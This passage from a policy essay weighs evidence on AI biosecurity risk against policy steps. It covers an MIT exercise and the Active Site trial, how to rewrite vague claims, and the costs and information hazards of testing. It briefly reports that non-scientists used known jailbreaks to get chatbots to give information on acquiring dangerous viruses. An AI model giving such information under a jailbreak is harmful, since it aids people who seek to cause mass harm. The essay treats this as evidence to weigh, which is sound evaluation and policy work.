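### Matching the evidence to the policy

The four standards help researchers produce and report better evidence, but they don't show which policies a result can support. The table below is an original synthesis, not an official scale. It assumes that a more burdensome policy needs stronger evidence.

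| Policy step | Evidence that can support it | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Further study | One clearly described success on any model, including an old one | A claim that doesn't identify the model or the test |
| Disclosure by developers | A repeatable result on a model people still use, or good reason to think that companies have relevant evidence that outsiders can't get | A success on a discontinued product, with no check on its successors |
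| Required testing | Results from recent models, with strong elicitation and a baseline, that make serious harm plausible | An alarming transcript from one expert's conversation with a chatbot |
| Restrictions on release or use | Added risk from current models, in the configuration the rule covers and on a task close to the harm, confirmed by an independent team | Written tasks alone, or a test without safeguards used as evidence about a protected product |

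Lawmakers shouldn't apply the table mechanically. If the potential harm is a pandemic, a restriction may be justified before anyone has all the evidence listed in the last row. In that case, lawmakers should acknowledge that they are acting on a forecast and set a date to review the rule. Some policies, such as DNA screening and rules on AI-generated abuse images, depend less on tests of frontier models.

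On its own, the MIT exercise supports only the first step. In mid-2023 it could also have supported disclosure, since it found gaps in the safeguards of chatbots in public use. Lawmakers could reasonably have asked the companies what they knew about those gaps and how they planned to close them. By February 2025, when the senators cited the exercise, its findings needed to be checked again on newer products. The MIT team also proposed that every new model larger than GPT-3 be independently evaluated, which needed stronger support than an hour of questions without a comparison group.

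The Active Site trial is much stronger evidence, but its result doesn't clearly favor one policy. The null result can't support a restriction based on the claim that mid-2025 models help novices make viruses, and the trial was too small to show that such models are harmless.

The trial and the online study of novices together made a reasonable case for required testing, because the trial left open whether the gain on written tasks carries over to practical work. A testing rule could require new trials with more participants, easier core tasks and some trained biologists. To go further and restrict models, lawmakers would need a clearer result from one of these trials or other strong evidence, such as verified cases of misuse.

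### Rewriting a policy claim

Much of the confusion comes from sentences that leave out what researchers tested. According to the senators' 2025 press release, AI can help people without laboratory training to identify, acquire and release viruses. The sentence gives no model, date, settings or baseline, and readers may assume that someone tested the whole sequence. A more accurate version would be:

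In spring 2023, three small groups of non-scientists at MIT spent an hour questioning GPT-4 and other public chatbots, and two of the groups used known jailbreaks. The chatbots suggested four viruses and provided information about acquiring them. The exercise included no laboratory work and no comparison group using only the internet.

The new version is several times as long, which is a drawback in a speech or press release. A shorter one could read, "In a one-hour exercise in 2023, GPT-4 and other chatbots, sometimes jailbroken, gave non-scientists information about acquiring dangerous viruses, but nobody tested whether a search engine would have done as well." It still includes the model, date, settings, baseline and task. Lawmakers can then state their policy conclusion separately, for example that the government should find out whether newer models help more.

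Reassuring claims should meet the same standard. Someone citing the Active Site trial as evidence that AI doesn't help novices make viruses could write that, in summer 2025, 5.2% of novices with unfiltered frontier models and 6.6% of those with only the internet completed three laboratory tasks that modelled part of the process. They should add that the trial was too small to rule out that AI doubles the completion rate.

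### Expense, delay and dangerous details

Better reporting takes little work, since a research team can usually describe its model, dates and settings in a paragraph or two. Gringras and Salahshoor intend VERSIO-AI to be a small addition to existing checklists. Better testing can be very expensive, with a trial like Active Site's estimated at $1.9 million. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a leading model could fund such a trial with about 1% of that or less, but most academics could not afford one. Requiring these trials would therefore leave lawmakers dependent on companies and a few government institutes for evidence.

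NIST recommends starting with cheaper tests and moving to more precise ones if the first results are inconclusive or suggest a danger. The EU's Code similarly allows tests during development that don't have to meet its full standard of rigour. This approach works only if the cheaper test rarely misses a real danger, because a miss may mean that nobody runs the second test. False alarms matter less because they lead only to an unnecessary second test.

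Making a study more rigorous can also make it less current. If companies used the full 30 business days that the Code allows before publication, a finding would appear six weeks late. The length of hacking task that models can complete would grow by about 13% in that time, at the AI Security Institute's estimated rate of progress. That length would roughly triple over the 13 months or so between a model's release and a typical journal article about it in Iacono's sample. Researchers can avoid much of this delay by publishing a preprint with a completed checklist before peer review.

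Requiring a long trial before every model release would delay products as well as research papers. Developers release new models every few months, so a year-long trial would amount to a ban on most releases. A more practical rule would require quick tests of each model and longer trials only when a model appears substantially more capable than those in the last trial.

Opponents of regulation could also use high standards to stall it. If lawmakers need an independently confirmed result on a current model before taking any action, companies can block them by refusing researchers access. Allowing weaker evidence to justify less burdensome steps reduces this risk, because lawmakers could then cite a refusal as a reason for a disclosure rule.

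The hardest conflict is between reproducibility and safety, because publishing every prompt in a jailbreak study makes the attack easier to copy as well as the results easier to check. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) suggests dividing information from biological safety tests into three levels. Researchers would publish the research question, the general field, the main findings and the study's limitations. They would share detailed methods and threat scenarios only with trusted organisations, and keep specific weaknesses in a model private. The level could change depending on what the test finds.

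This arrangement would keep most of the dangerous details from the public, but lawmakers would have to rely on summaries. The Frontier Model Forum puts information about model enhancements in the middle level. If this includes elicitation, the public could learn that a model failed a test without learning how hard the testers had tried. The Forum represents AI companies, which also have commercial reasons to keep weaknesses private.

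Independent reviewers can reduce the problem by examining the confidential material and reporting whether it supports the public claim. Under the EU's Code, the AI Office receives a fuller report than the public. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before release, follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard and has published some of its reports independently of the developers. A lawmaker who can't see the prompts or the biological details can still ask such a reviewer which model the company tested, how much effort went into elicitation, and whether the baseline was fair.
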